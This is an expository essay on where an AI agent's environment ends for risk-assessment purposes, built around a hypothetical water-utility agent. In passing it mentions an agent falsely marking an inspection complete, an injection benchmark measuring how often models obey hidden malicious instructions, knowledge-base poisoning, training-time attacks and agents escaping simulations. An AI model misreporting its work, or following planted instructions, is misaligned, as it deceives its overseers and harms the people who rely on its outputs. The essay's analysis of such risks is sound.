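# How the scope of an AI agent's environment is defined in risk assessment

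## What an agent, an environment and a risk assessment are

An AI agent is a system that takes in information and acts on something outside itself in pursuit of a goal. Its environment is everything outside it that can affect it or that it can affect. A risk assessment is a structured attempt to work out what harm an activity could do, how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Assessing an agent's risk therefore requires deciding how far its environment extends, and assessors who don't consider the question still set a limit by leaving things out. The environment of a warehouse robot used to seem obviously limited to things like the floor, the shelves and the people walking about. Many agents are now language models that work through other software, and their environment includes databases, computer networks, markets and the machinery of factories and utilities. Assessors differ on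 whether it also includes the natural environment (air, water, soil, climate and living things).

Suppose a water utility runs an agent of this newer sort. The agent reads data from sensors at the treatment works, edits the maintenance records, orders chemicals from suppliers and proposes how much of each chemical to add to the water. A human operator reads each proposal and decides whether to act on it. Because the agent does not act on the water directly, whether the water belongs to its environment depends on the definition used.

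### Agents and their environments

Textbooks usually explain agents by a loop of observation and action. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook on systems that learn by trial and error, call the decision maker the agent and everything outside it the environment. Time runs in steps. At step t the agent receives some representation of the environment's state, Sₜ, and picks an action, Aₜ. One step later it receives a new state, Sₜ₊₁, and a reward, Rₜ₊₁, which is a number that stands for success at the task. The history of an agent in its environment then looks like this:

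S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂, S₂, A₂, R₃, …

In the basic version of the theory, a single function, p(s′, r | s, a), describes everything the environment does. It gives the probability that state s′ and reward r follow when the agent takes action a in state s. This works only if the state includes every fact about the past that affects the future.

One of Sutton and Barto's examples resembles the water agent. A learning system runs a bioreactor, a vat of nutrients and bacteria that produces useful chemicals. Its actions are target temperatures and stirring rates, which it passes to lower-level controllers. Its states are sensor readings together with a description of the ingredients and the target chemical, and its reward might be the rate of production. Formally, the environment is everything outside the agent, but the model represents it only through these states and the reward, neither of which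 covers what happens to any waste from the vat. This omission is not a defect in a book about learning, but a risk assessor who used the same states and rewards would also leave out the waste.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig gave the best-known general definition in their 1995 textbook, where an agent is anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, pointed out that this definition depends heavily on what counts as the environment. If the environment is whatever supplies input and receives output, every computer program is an agent. Their narrower definition requires an autonomous agent to be within and "a part of" an environment, to sense and act on that environment over time, to follow its own agenda, and to act so as to affect what it will sense later. This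 excludes a payroll program, because its output does not normally change its later input and because it stops after each run. Franklin and Graesser accept that their definition still includes a thermostat, which they treat as one of the drawbacks of having a definition at all.

Franklin and Graesser also hold that a system is an agent only relative to some environment. For example, a robot whose only sensors are cameras is not an agent in the dark. They do not require the environment to be physical, and they place agents in operating systems, databases and networks. By contrast, a 1991 definition by Brustoloni, which they quote, required action "in the real world" and so excluded software.

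The water agent meets their conditions because its actions change what it later reads. Its orders change the chemical stock level, and its proposed doses change the water if the operator agrees to them. In a risk assessment, though, the feedback requirement can mislead, because an agent may damage things it will never sense. Poole and Mackworth, in the textbook section *Agents Situated in Environments*, note that something can affect what an agent does only if it affects one of the agent's inputs. If the utility has no sensor in the river below its works, the agent's proposal can still affect the river, even though the river cannot affect the agent's next proposal.

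More recent definitions do not settle how far the environment extends. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) lists seven, from Russell and Norvig's onwards. Four mention an environment but set no limit on it. The other three, all from 2023 or later, mention goals, planning and action but not an environment. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of thirty agents, includes "environmental interaction" among the properties of an agent and explains it as interacting directly with the world through tools and APIs (the interfaces by which one program calls another). Read strictly, "directly" would include the water agent's chemical orders but exclude its dosing proposals, which affect the water only if a person acts on them.

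### The parts of a language-model agent

A language model on its own takes in text and outputs text. It has no memory between calls, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains, and although it can output a request to use a tool, other software has to carry out the request. One part of that software, which practitioners often call the scaffolding, supplies the model with its instructions, descriptions of its tools and a format for its replies. Another part, the harness, calls the model in a loop, executes the tool calls, returns the results and determines when to stop. Usage is unsettled, and many people use "harness" to mean everything except the model.

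An agent's short-term memory is the text the model can see during a single run, and its long-term memory is information the software stores elsewhere and retrieves when it is relevant. An agent acts through its tools. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for organisations from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists writing to databases, controlling devices and performing transactions among the things tools can do. Permissions are the actions an agent is authorised to take with its tools, and they can be fine-grained. The AI developer Anthropic lets its users mark each action as always allowed, blocked or in need of approval, so an agent can, for example, read a calendar freely but must ask before it sends an invitation.

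IMDA distinguishes the range of actions an agent can take from its autonomy, which is how far it decides its own steps. The water agent has a modest range of actions. It may read the sensor data but not alter them, read and write the maintenance records, place orders, and propose a dose but not set one. Its autonomy depends on other things, such as whether it is instructed to follow a set procedure for reordering chlorine or to use its judgment.

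The word "environment" also has its own meanings in this literature. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* lists the model, the harness, the tools and the environment as the four components of an agent. It defines the environment as the product in which the agent runs and the files, websites and systems the agent can access. This makes the environment part of the agent, which is one of several signs that people disagree about where an agent ends. Hugging Face, writing about training models, uses the word for anything that takes in an action, updates its own state and returns an observation, with a file system as a simple example. Both definitions suit people who configure products or train models. For the water agent, they would most naturally cover the utility's databases and ordering system.

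Permissions are a convenient way to define an agent's environment because they are already written down, but they can leave out things the agent affects indirectly. IMDA correctly notes that an agent with read-only access to a database cannot affect that database, but the agent may still affect what the database describes. For example, the water agent can only read the sensor data, yet its dosing proposals may change every quantity the sensors measure.

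### Risk as a set of triplets

The most useful definition of risk for present purposes is also one of the oldest in the field. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, start from the thought that risk needs both uncertainty and damage. An heir who does not know whether an estate is worth one million dollars or two is uncertain but hardly at risk. To analyse risk, they say, is to answer three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each answer is a triplet, and the risk is the whole set of them:

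R = {(sᵢ, fᵢ, cᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

R now stands for risk, not reward. The scenario is sᵢ, its likelihood is fᵢ, and its consequences are cᵢ. Kaplan and Garrick wrote p for likelihood and x for consequences. *The Missing Variable* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) writes f and c, as here, and uses the definition for safety-critical systems that contain AI.

Kaplan and Garrick keep the whole list of scenarios and reject the common definition of risk as probability times consequence, because the product can make a rare disaster equal to a frequent nuisance. If the analyst orders the scenarios by damage and adds up the probabilities from the worst end, the resulting curve shows the chance of at least each level of damage. When there are several kinds of damage, such as deaths and lost property, a single curve is not enough, and each cᵢ has several entries. In *The Words of Risk Analysis*,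 Kaplan (1997) gives the example of a fire or explosion with a likelihood of 0.01%, whose consequences are $100,000, two injuries, environmental problems and embarrassment. He lists "environment" among the things that may suffer damage, along with people, property, wildlife and reputation. He uses the word for something close to the natural environment, which is much narrower than everything outside an agent.

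Kaplan advises starting with a clear description of the scenario in which everything goes as planned, which he labels s₀. The other scenarios are departures from it. For the water agent, s₀ might be that the sensors report correctly, the records match the state of the pumps, the right chemicals arrive on time, and the operator receives sensible proposals and acts on them. Writing even this description requires someone to decide that the pumps, suppliers and operator belong in it.

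### Where the environment enters the assessment

The definition of the environment affects the triplets at three points. One is the agent's reach, meaning everything its actions can change, directly or through people and other systems. Reach determines which scenarios the analyst lists. Suppose the water agent marks a pump inspection as complete when nobody has carried it out. If its reach ends at the maintenance records, the scenario is only a false entry in a database. If its reach includes the people who rely on the records, the scenario also includes the crew skipping the pump, the pump failing, and partly treated water leaving the works. IMDA describes a similar chain in supply management, where a model makes up an inventory figure and later steps order too much or too little stock.

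The choice of how far to follow the chain of events also changes the likelihoods. A false entry is more likely than a false entry followed by a pump failure, so an analyst who follows the chain further will assign lower likelihoods to larger consequences.

Critics of a well-known reactor safety study complained that no list of scenarios is ever complete. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding a category, "other", for everything the analysts had not thought of. They argue that its likelihood can be estimated from the fact that such scenarios have not happened yet, since otherwise they would be on the list by name. This reasoning works for scenarios nobody has imagined, but not for those that a definition of the environment excludes, because they may already have happened. For example, an assessment that defines the environment as a database could omit pump failures caused by skipped inspections,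 even if there had been many.

Flehmig and colleagues worry instead that the triplets give more weight to failures of components than to failures in the interactions between an AI system, its operators and the organisation around them. They propose multiplying the set by a factor between 0 and 2, which lowers the risk when these fit together well and raises it when they do not. The worry is reasonable for an agent whose proposals pass through a person. But the factor can only scale triplets that are already listed, so it cannot account for a tired operator who accepts a bad dose if nobody has listed that scenario.

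The losses counted are the kinds of damage, and the parties suffering it, that an assessment includes. They determine what the analyst enters under cᵢ. In the pump failure example, the utility's finance department would enter the repair and perhaps a fine, a health authority would enter illness among customers, and an ecologist would enter damage to the river. All three could agree on what happened and how likely it was. An assessment with a wide reach may still count few kinds of loss. For example, an analyst may trace the water to the river but record only what the spill cost the utility. IMDA, writing for organisations that deploy agents, ties the severity of a failure partly to the number and importance of the business processes the agent supports. Fish deaths in the river may not interrupt any business process, so this criterion could leave them out.

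The last point of entry is the time horizon, which is how long after an action its effects still count. In *The role of time in risk and risk analysis*, Logan, Aven and colleagues distinguish the period over which analysts observe an activity (τ) from the time after each event during which consequences count (η). Analysts easily confuse the two. The paper's example is Hurricane Maria, which struck Puerto Rico in 2017. The excess deaths number 534 with a horizon of one month and 1,654 with a horizon of six months. The shorter horizon leaves out people who died later because infrastructure had failed and water quality had suffered.

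If the utility confuses the two periods and counts consequences only until its fixed-term trial of the agent ends, then η for each event is the time left in the trial, and a mistake on the last day will appear to have almost no consequences. Logan and colleagues allow for this by continuing to count consequences for a set time after observation ends. How long that time should be is a separate question. Their paper mentions the assessment of the Yucca Mountain nuclear waste site, which covered 10,000 years. Few people would expect that for a system that orders chlorine, but an assessment that stops at the next quarterly report would miss a chemical that builds up slowly in river sediment, which a longer one would include.

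Kaplan and Garrick believed that their definition made risk objective in the sense that two rational people with identical evidence must assess it identically. They knew that risk depends on what the observer knows. A man about to put his hand in his mailbox sees no risk, while those who know that somebody has put a rattlesnake inside see a great deal. Telling him about the snake ends the disagreement. Sharing evidence does not settle a disagreement about an agent's environment, because reach, losses counted and time horizon are not items of evidence. Two analysts with all of the utility's sensor readings and maintenance records can still produce different sets of triplets if only one of them thinks the assessment should include the river.

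## Where the agent ends and its environment begins

Two analysts who agree that the river is part of the environment may still disagree about where the agent ends. Suppose the water agent keeps a file of notes for later use. One analyst treats the file as part of the agent, and the other treats it as part of the environment. If a wrong note leads to a bad dosing proposal, the first will say that the agent failed, and the second will say that it received bad information.

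### The rule of arbitrary control

The best-known rule for separating an agent from its environment comes from *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook that sets out the loop of states, actions and rewards. Under this rule, anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to its environment. A robot's controller can set any voltage within its range, but it cannot directly set the arm's position, because the arm may be heavy, worn or blocked. The robot's own motors, joints and sensors are therefore part of the environment, as are an animal's muscles and skeleton. The reward is also part of the environment, even if the robot's hardware computes it, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will.

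The line between agent and environment need not follow the surface of the body. Sutton and Barto use it to state a learning problem, and it marks the limit of the agent's control, not of its knowledge. Someone can know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it. They also allow the line to move with the analyst's purpose. In one exercise, they ask whether a driver's actions are movements of the pedals and wheel, the turning force of the tyres on the road, twitches of the muscles, or choices of where to go, and whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one answer. They partly answer this in their text by saying that choosing the states, actions and rewards of a task fixes the line for that task.

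A language model can output any text, but it cannot stop the harness from rejecting its requests. On a strict reading, then, the agent is the model alone, and the harness is part of the environment. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the agent as the model plus the harness. The environment then holds the state of the task, such as application records.

Read strictly, the rule would also make a deployed model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, part of its environment, since the model usually cannot change them, yet hardly anyone would describe them that way. The rule seems to work best when people already agree on what is making the choices and want to know how far those choices extend. Even then the answer may change, since Gupta (2024) suggests in *The Agent-Environment Boundary* that the distinction between actions and observations can shift as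 an agent's control and understanding grow.

### Moving the line without changing the behaviour

*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows that an agent's value function, which gives the reward it can expect from each state, can depend on where one draws the boundary between agent and environment, even when the system stays the same. In many experiments with video games, for example, software shrinks the screen image before the learning system receives it. Counting this step as part of the agent gives a different value function from counting it as part of the environment.

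Jiang's smallest example, which has two situations and one action, can be adapted to the water works. Each morning the river water is clear or cloudy, with equal probability. The only action earns a reward of 1 on clear days and 0 on cloudy days. A pre-processing step replaces both readings with "normal", so the learner has to predict the same reward every day, and it predicts 0.5.

If the step is part of the agent, the environment has two states, with values

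V(clear) = 1 and V(cloudy) = 0,

and the prediction is wrong by 0.5 every day. If the step is part of the environment, there is one state, with value

V(normal) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5,

and the prediction is exactly right. The learner does the same thing and earns the same average reward in both cases.

The difference affects how much reward can be guaranteed. A standard result guarantees that, with ideal data, the learner's average reward is at least v* − 2√e, where v* is the best achievable average and e is the mean squared error of the best prediction available to the learner. If the step is part of the environment, e is 0 and the guarantee is 0.5. Placing the step in the agent instead raises e to 0.25 and lowers the guarantee to 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5, which is useless because the reward is never below 0.

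A second action, which earns 1 on cloudy days and 0 on clear days, makes the consequence for risk clearer. If the pre-processing step is part of the agent, the best policy uses the original reading and earns 1 every day, so an agent that averages 0.5 is performing badly. If the step is part of the environment, no policy can average more than 0.5, and the same agent is doing as well as it can. The utility would have the same number of bad days either way, but they would count as the agent's mistakes only in the first case. Jiang accordingly lists the optimal policy and its value among the quantities that depend on the boundary. The expected return of a fixed policy does not depend on it.

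### Frames and symmetry

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) make the broader claim that whether a system is an agent at all depends on a frame of reference. They give four conditions for agency: the system has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that judging each condition requires a commitment from the observer. A frame consists of all four commitments, so the boundary is only one part of it. For the boundary, they borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a stick may count as part of the person holding it, depending on the activity. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables the analyst puts into a causal model. An observer can describe even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° as having the goal of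 doing so. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output is enough, but not if the rule itself has to change.

Abel and colleagues make a philosophical argument and leave a formal definition of frames, and a proof, to later work. They make a good case that an observer must choose a frame. Their stronger claim, that the choices involved are arbitrary, is less convincing because they also suggest that predictive or explanatory power might be a reason to prefer one frame to another.

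*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as a function that takes a history ending in an observation and gives probabilities for the next action. An environment takes a history ending in an action and gives probabilities for the next observation. Swapping the labels "action" and "observation" turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. The agent's influence on what it observes therefore equals the environment's susceptibility to the agent, and vice versa. The paper gives the example of a poker game between Alice and Bob, in which each player is an agent and also the other's environment, because each player's moves are the other's observations.

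The agent and its environment are symmetric in form but may be very unequal in other ways. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a hidden state of 0 or 1. One action resets the state at random, the other holds it in place, and the observations are noisy. A model needs infinitely many states to predict this environment under every possible sequence of actions, because each further hold adds evidence about the hidden value. But a particular controller that never holds more than twice in a row can be in only finitely many situations, so a finite model can predict the controller and environment together. A utility that studies its works only through the agent's logs will get a model of the works as this agent uses them, which may fail when a new version of the agent acts differently.

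### Memory, databases, other agents and people

The water agent can write whatever it likes in its notes, so under the rule of arbitrary control they are part of the agent, at least while nobody else can edit them. Zhang and colleagues also count the memory that a harness keeps during a run as part of the agent. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, instead describes memory as an external store that connects the model's frozen knowledge with a changing environment. The maintenance records are a harder case. The agent can write any entry there too, so on a strict reading the words "inspection complete" are part of the agent, while the pump is part of the environment. Nobody at the utility would describe the records that way, because the maintenance crew relies on them and edits them. The rule does not include who else uses a file, which matters a great deal to the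 risk.

A retrieval database is a store of documents that the software searches for material to show the model. If the agent can only read the database, the rule makes it part of the environment, but it may still serve as memory. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, trained simple learning systems to find a goal on a 13 × 13 grid. A system with 16 adjustable weights per action that could see the shortest path earned more reward than one with 64 that could not. The path was fixed, so the learner was using a part of its environment that it could read but not alter. These were small navigation tasks, and the benefit for a language model could be quite different. Relying on a database in this way also creates a security risk. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents, notes that poisoned entries in a knowledge base can steer an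 agent's later behaviour. An assessor who treats the database only as environment may overlook a place where someone could change what the agent does.

Some agents hand parts of a task to sub-agents. The main agent can send any instruction but cannot dictate what the sub-agent does with it, so under the rule the sub-agent is part of the environment. Sutton and Barto accept this for robots, where one agent's high-level decisions form part of the state that a lower-level agent faces. Zhang and colleagues count sub-agents as part of the agent. This is better for most risk assessments, because the same organisation usually configures both the main agent and its sub-agents and can switch them all off. If the utility classed its own sub-agents as part of the environment, it might treat their errors as outside events, like bad weather.

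Under the rule, another company's agent is part of the environment. Suppose the chemical supplier uses its own agent to take orders. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that each agent divides the world differently, with the other agents in its environment. The utility's assessor will probably take the supplier's agent as given, and the supplier's assessor will do the same with the utility's. The utility's agent might then order early because deliveries are slow, while the supplier's agent delays deliveries because the orders look inflated. Both companies contribute to this loop, but neither assessment has to include it.

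The human operator is also part of the environment, because the agent cannot make the operator accept a dose. The person who gives the agent its instructions is outside the agent for the further reason that the instructions, like the reward, define the task. But if the question is how well the utility doses its water, an analyst may reasonably treat the agent and the operator together as one larger agent. The dose is then an action of the larger agent, rather than only a proposal.

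### Whether the assessed risk is a matter of choice

These cases suggest an argument that threatens the whole idea of assessing an agent's risk:

1. To assess an agent's risk is to list the scenarios in which what it does leads to loss, with their likelihoods and consequences.
2. What counts as something the agent does, and what as something that happens to it, depends on where the agent ends.
3. No fact about the system settles where the agent ends, so the assessor has to choose.
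4. The assessed risk therefore depends partly on the assessor's choice.

A sceptic could add a fifth step, that no choice is more correct than another and so no assessment is either.

The first premise applies Kaplan and Garrick's triplets to agents. The second has some experimental support. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in three harnesses on 128 simulated tasks, each containing a hidden malicious instruction. GLM-5.2 did what the attacker wanted in 12.6% of runs in Nanobot, 23.8% in Hermes and 54.7% in OpenClaw. It was the safest of the four models tested in Nanobot, but in OpenClaw MiniMax M3 was much safer, at 31.2%. The risk of GLM-5.2 therefore has no definite value until someone specifies what surrounds the model. However, changing the harness changes the system itself, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of redrawing the boundary between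 agent and environment.

The third premise is too strong. Engineers decide whether an agent's knowledge sits in the weights, a notes file or a database, and Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, call the boundary a design choice that matters for performance. But once the system exists, some boundaries are better than others, depending on who can edit a file, who can switch off a sub-agent and what the assessment is for. Several reasonable boundaries will often remain, which is enough to support the fourth step but not the fifth.

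### What the line leaves unchanged

Arguably, the total harm in the world does not depend on where the line between agent and environment is drawn. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) makes this mathematically precise. A Cartesian frame consists of a set of options for the agent, a set of possible states of the environment, and a function that gives the outcome of each combination. Suppose a team of two chooses x and y under conditions z, with outcome f(x, y, z). If the whole team is the agent, its choice is (x, y) and the environment is z. Moving the second member into the environment, which the paper calls externalizing, leaves the agent with the choice x and makes the environment (y, z). The function f is the same in both frames.

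If the agent's proposal, the operator's decision and the condition of the utility's works and the river stay the same, the same water goes into the river whether the operator is counted as part of the agent or part of its environment. This agrees with Jiang's finding that the expected return of a fixed policy does not depend on where the boundary is drawn.

The line between agent and environment affects what people test. When Zhang and colleagues combined several models with four harnesses, the ranking of the harnesses varied with the model. A team that tested one model in one harness could not have discovered this. The line also affects whom people hold responsible. If the water agent marks an inspection as complete because of an out-of-date note, people may blame the agent's developer or whoever maintains the notes. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that some failures occur only when a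 particular model behaviour combines with a particular feature of the harness, and blaming either part alone for those failures would be a mistake.

People also tend to look for safeguards in whichever part they blame, the agent or its environment. A utility that blames the agent may change the agent's instructions or narrow its permissions. One that blames the environment may restrict who can edit the notes, or give the operator more time to check each proposal. This is partly why safety engineers draw boundaries of their own.

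The reply refutes the sceptic's fifth step, because an assessment can be wrong about harm that does not depend on anyone's definitions. It is a weaker reason to stop caring where the line is drawn. The total harm stays the same only while the system does, and most assessments are meant to change the system. If the utility retrains the model and leaves the notes open to tampering, next year's harm may well differ from what it would have been if the utility had drawn the line elsewhere.

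The reply also assumes that the account leaves nothing out. Externalizing moves the operator's decision across the line but keeps it in f. Leaving out the river is instead closer to what Garrabrant and colleagues call coarsening, which merges several detailed outcomes into one. In their example, a person enjoys an apple and an orange equally, so a frame that records only enjoyment no longer shows which fruit the person ate. An assessor who records only whether the dose met its target merges a clean river with a polluted one, and moving the operator, the notes or the database across the line will not separate them again.

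The reply therefore works for the line between the agent and its environment, but not for the environment's outer limit. The assessment leaves out harm beyond that limit, wherever the line between agent and environment is drawn. In *Lifeworld Analysis*, Agre and Horswill observed that a person's environment starts where the person leaves off but "has no clear ending-point", and that distant circumstances belong to it if they have consequences for that person's life.

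## Physical, virtual and human-mediated environments

One way to define the limits of an agent's environment is to list the kinds of thing it may contain. Governments have written such lists into their definitions of AI, and researchers have used them to sort agents. Over time the lists have come to include software, data and people as well as physical surroundings. Most still have no clear category for software in which changes have real consequences, such as a bank's ledger.

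### From "real" to "physical"

The OECD's 2019 definition of an AI system covered machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments". In November 2023, member countries revised the definition and, among other changes, replaced "real" with "physical". The OECD explained that "physical" matched the language of other international processes, and that "real" implied that virtual environments are not real. It considers them real because they accept real actions from the AI system and give it real sensory inputs.

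This is correct, but it does not help much with risk. A video game and a stock exchange both accept real actions and return real inputs, and both are virtual under the 2023 wording. But an assessor wants to know whether anybody outside the software loses something when its state changes, and the two differ greatly in that respect. The 2019 wording was muddled, but an analyst who thought of the exchange as real could at least have called it that.

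In March 2024 the OECD (2024) published an explanatory memorandum on the new definition. It describes an "environment or context" as a space that a system can observe, at least partly, through data and sensors, and can influence through actuators, which carry out its actions. The space can include human behaviour, and people can serve as sensors or actuators.

The operator who reads the water agent's proposal and sets the dose is therefore an actuator, so the water is part of the agent's environment even though the agent never touches it. The river below the works is harder to classify because the utility has no sensor there. If residents report dead fish and somebody passes their reports to the agent, the residents are sensors and the river is observable. If nobody passes the reports on, a strict reader could exclude the river, but it would be odd for the scope of a risk assessment to depend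 on whether the utility forwards complaints.

The European Union's AI Act uses almost the same words as the OECD. The original proposal, reproduced by EU Monitor, referred to outputs that influence the system's environment, "be it in a physical or digital dimension". Article 3(1) of the final text refers to outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments". The Act explains "environments" only in Recital 12, which the European Commission reproduces on its *Recital 12* page, as "the contexts in which the AI systems operate".

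The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) describe physical environments as containing tangible objects, such as a robot arm, and virtual ones as including digital spaces, data flows and software ecosystems. The guidelines also distinguish recommendations, which people evaluate, from decisions, which take effect without human intervention. The water agent's dosing proposals are recommendations while the operator enters the dose and would become decisions if the software entered it, but the agent counts as an AI system in both cases.

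According to the Commission, AI systems affect "the environments in which they are deployed". A utility could take this to mean its own works and software, while a campaigner could reply that an output can influence a river several kilometres away. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning. The definition offers little help to either side because it is meant to determine which systems the Act covers, and the Commission expects most of those systems to face no requirements under it. The OECD's *What is AI?* similarly warns that applying its definition in a specific context may require further criteria to narrow it. The phrase "physical or virtual" makes clear that software can be part of an environment but doesn't set the environment's limits.

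### The wider word in research on agents

*The Emerged Security and Privacy of LLM Agent* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) explicitly widens "environment" to cover both natural and physical surroundings and the "complex networks of digital and cyber systems" with which agents interact. This includes industrial control systems, the computers and equipment that run physical processes. He, Zhu and colleagues expect malicious agents to threaten safety, the economy, ecosystems and the stability of society. For example, an agent that falsifies temperature or pressure readings could damage equipment, stop production and harm people and the natural environment.

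Their survey puts effects on humans and on other agents under separate headings, so it excludes people from the environment, whereas the OECD includes them. The same illness among a utility's customers would be an effect on the environment under the OECD's definition and an effect on humans in the survey. The difference causes no problem as long as the assessment includes both headings.

In a hypothetical case from He and colleagues' survey, "environment" refers to both the simulation where an agent trains and the natural world. A smart-home agent learns to manage energy in a simulated house. An attacker interferes with its training, and it learns that leaving the lights and appliances on all day saves energy. In a real house it then wastes electricity and raises carbon emissions, which the survey calls a burden on "the environment". The case gives a good reason not to dismiss a simulation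 as harmless when the agent will later be used outside it.

Other surveys divide environments into two types. *LLM as OS, Agents as Apps* (2023) separates single-agent applications in physical environments, which consist of tangible things, from those in virtual or digital environments. *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (2023) contrasts physical environments with simulated ones. An agent can make countless attempts in a simulation, but its errors in a physical environment may cause real and sometimes irreversible harm.

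Each of these divisions is reasonable, but treating them as the same division makes everything that is not physical seem both digital and simulated, so mistakes in digital systems seem to have no consequences. *LLM-Powered AI Agent Systems and Their Applications in Industry* (2025) labels software agents "Sandbox Environment", a term that normally means an isolated place for testing, although it describes these agents as influencing the world through databases, APIs and the internet. *Empowering Real-World* (2025) calls a code interpreter, a browser's page structure or an API a perfectly faithful simulator of its own world, in which trial and error has little consequence. This is true of a code interpreter with no network connection, but not of the API through which the water agent orders chlorine, where a second attempt may result in a second delivery.

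*A Survey on Trustworthy LLM Agents* (Yu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) classes robots, vehicles and industry as physical environments, and the web, health care and finance as digital ones. Mistakes in health care and finance can do real harm, so the label "digital" describes how an agent acts but leaves open how much its actions matter.

Newer work on robots keeps the two-part division, often for good reasons. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) defines a virtual environment as one that a computer simulates, and a real environment as the physical one, including its objects and people. A program can set or reset the state of a virtual environment, but somebody has to do physical work to restore a real one. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) similarly attributes much of digital agents' success to environments that are easy to copy and reset. These differences matter for training robots,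 but a utility's live maintenance database fits neither definition in *Self-Improving Embodied Agents*. A program can set its state, as in a virtual environment, but it is the database the crew uses, not a simulation.

*Physical AI* (2026) classifies agents by what they change and avoids the word "simulated". A digital agent mainly changes informational states, for example by editing files, and a physical agent changes physical states through a body. A digital agent's actions may have physical consequences when an external system carries them out, but the agent still counts as digital because its immediate actions are digital. This distinction is clear enough, and it suits engineers who want to know what sort of machine they are building. An assessor who used it to set the scope would need to trace a digital agent's actions through to their physical consequences.

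### Simulated, mediated and physical environments

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer a more detailed scheme, intended for governance. They define an agent's efficacy as its ability to perceive and causally affect its environment. Efficacy depends on how much control the agent has over outcomes and how consequential the environment is for human life and well-being.

They grade control on four levels. At the lowest level, an agent can observe its environment but not change it. An agent with minor impact, which their matrix labels "constrained", has few actions or only weak ones, and its effects are usually local and temporary. An agent with intermediate impact can make substantial, lasting changes to several parameters or systems, and one with comprehensive impact has close to full control of the environment.

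They suggest empowerment, an agent's capacity to influence its own future sensory inputs, as a possible measure. On a scale from 0 to 1, the constrained level ends at 0.33 and the comprehensive level starts at 0.67. Like Franklin and Graesser's feedback requirement, this measure would not count any damage that the agent cannot sense.

For the environments themselves, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel look at whether changes persist, whether anyone can reverse them, and what they mean for other actors. They arrive at three types:

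- In a simulated environment, the agent works within controlled boundaries, and people can often reset the state.
- In a mediated environment, the agent can affect the world outside a simulation, but only through people who interpret its outputs, make decisions or take action.
- In a physical environment, the agent can affect tangible objects without a person in between, and the changes persist and may be irreversible.

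The level of impact and the type of environment together determine a score from E.0 to E.5 for potential impact and the associated risk.

| Causal impact | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |
| Intermediate | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Constrained | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Observation only | E.0 | E.0 | E.0 |

Above the bottom row the scores follow a simple rule. If i = 1, 2, 3 numbers the levels of impact from constrained to comprehensive, and j = 1, 2, 3 numbers the environments from simulated to physical, then

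E = i + j − 1.

One step up in control therefore counts for exactly as much as one step towards the physical world.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel apply the scores to four example systems. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, gets E.1. It has mastered the game but cannot change the rules or anything beyond the board. ChatGPT-3.5 without tools gets E.2, because it can influence what people think and decide but cannot act online by itself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools gets E.3, and a Waymo self-driving car gets E.4.

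Adding the two numbers loses information. E.3 covers an agent with complete control of a simulation, an agent with intermediate influence through people, and a robot with very limited powers, but these need quite different safeguards. Kaplan and Garrick rejected the product of probability and consequence, which loses information in a similar way. The sum also ranks an agent that fully controls a simulated city (E.3) above one that gives patients a limited range of advice about their medicines (E.2).

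If an agent breaks out of a simulation, the danger comes from its ability to leave, so that ability should have its own entry. This holds even if, as a defender of the matrix could argue, an agent able to take over a whole simulation might also be able to escape it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention researchers' concern that highly capable agents could escape such confinement. They present the scores as rough guides for use before deployment, accept that the weights may need adjusting, and suggest adding speed, scale and reversibility thresholds. These additions would improve the matrix, but it would no longer be simple.

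### The water agent with and without its operator

The water agent's dosing belongs in the mediated column as long as a person enters the dose. If the agent's proposals can only move the chlorine level within a narrow safe band, the effects are local and temporary, so the impact is constrained and the score is E.2. If the agent can propose lasting changes to several chemicals at once, intermediate impact seems more accurate, and the score is E.3.

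If the utility instead lets the agent set the dose itself, the column changes from mediated to physical and each score rises by one, to E.3 or E.4. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention controllers of critical infrastructure as an example of E.5, but they mean systems with comprehensive control, and an agent that adjusts one stage of treatment has far less control than that.

*Physical AI* would probably still class the agent as digital, because it sends a number to an external system and that system moves the pump. This classification depends on whether the pump counts as part of the agent, but the effect on the customers' water is the same either way, so an assessor has good reason to follow Kasirzadeh and Gabriel here.

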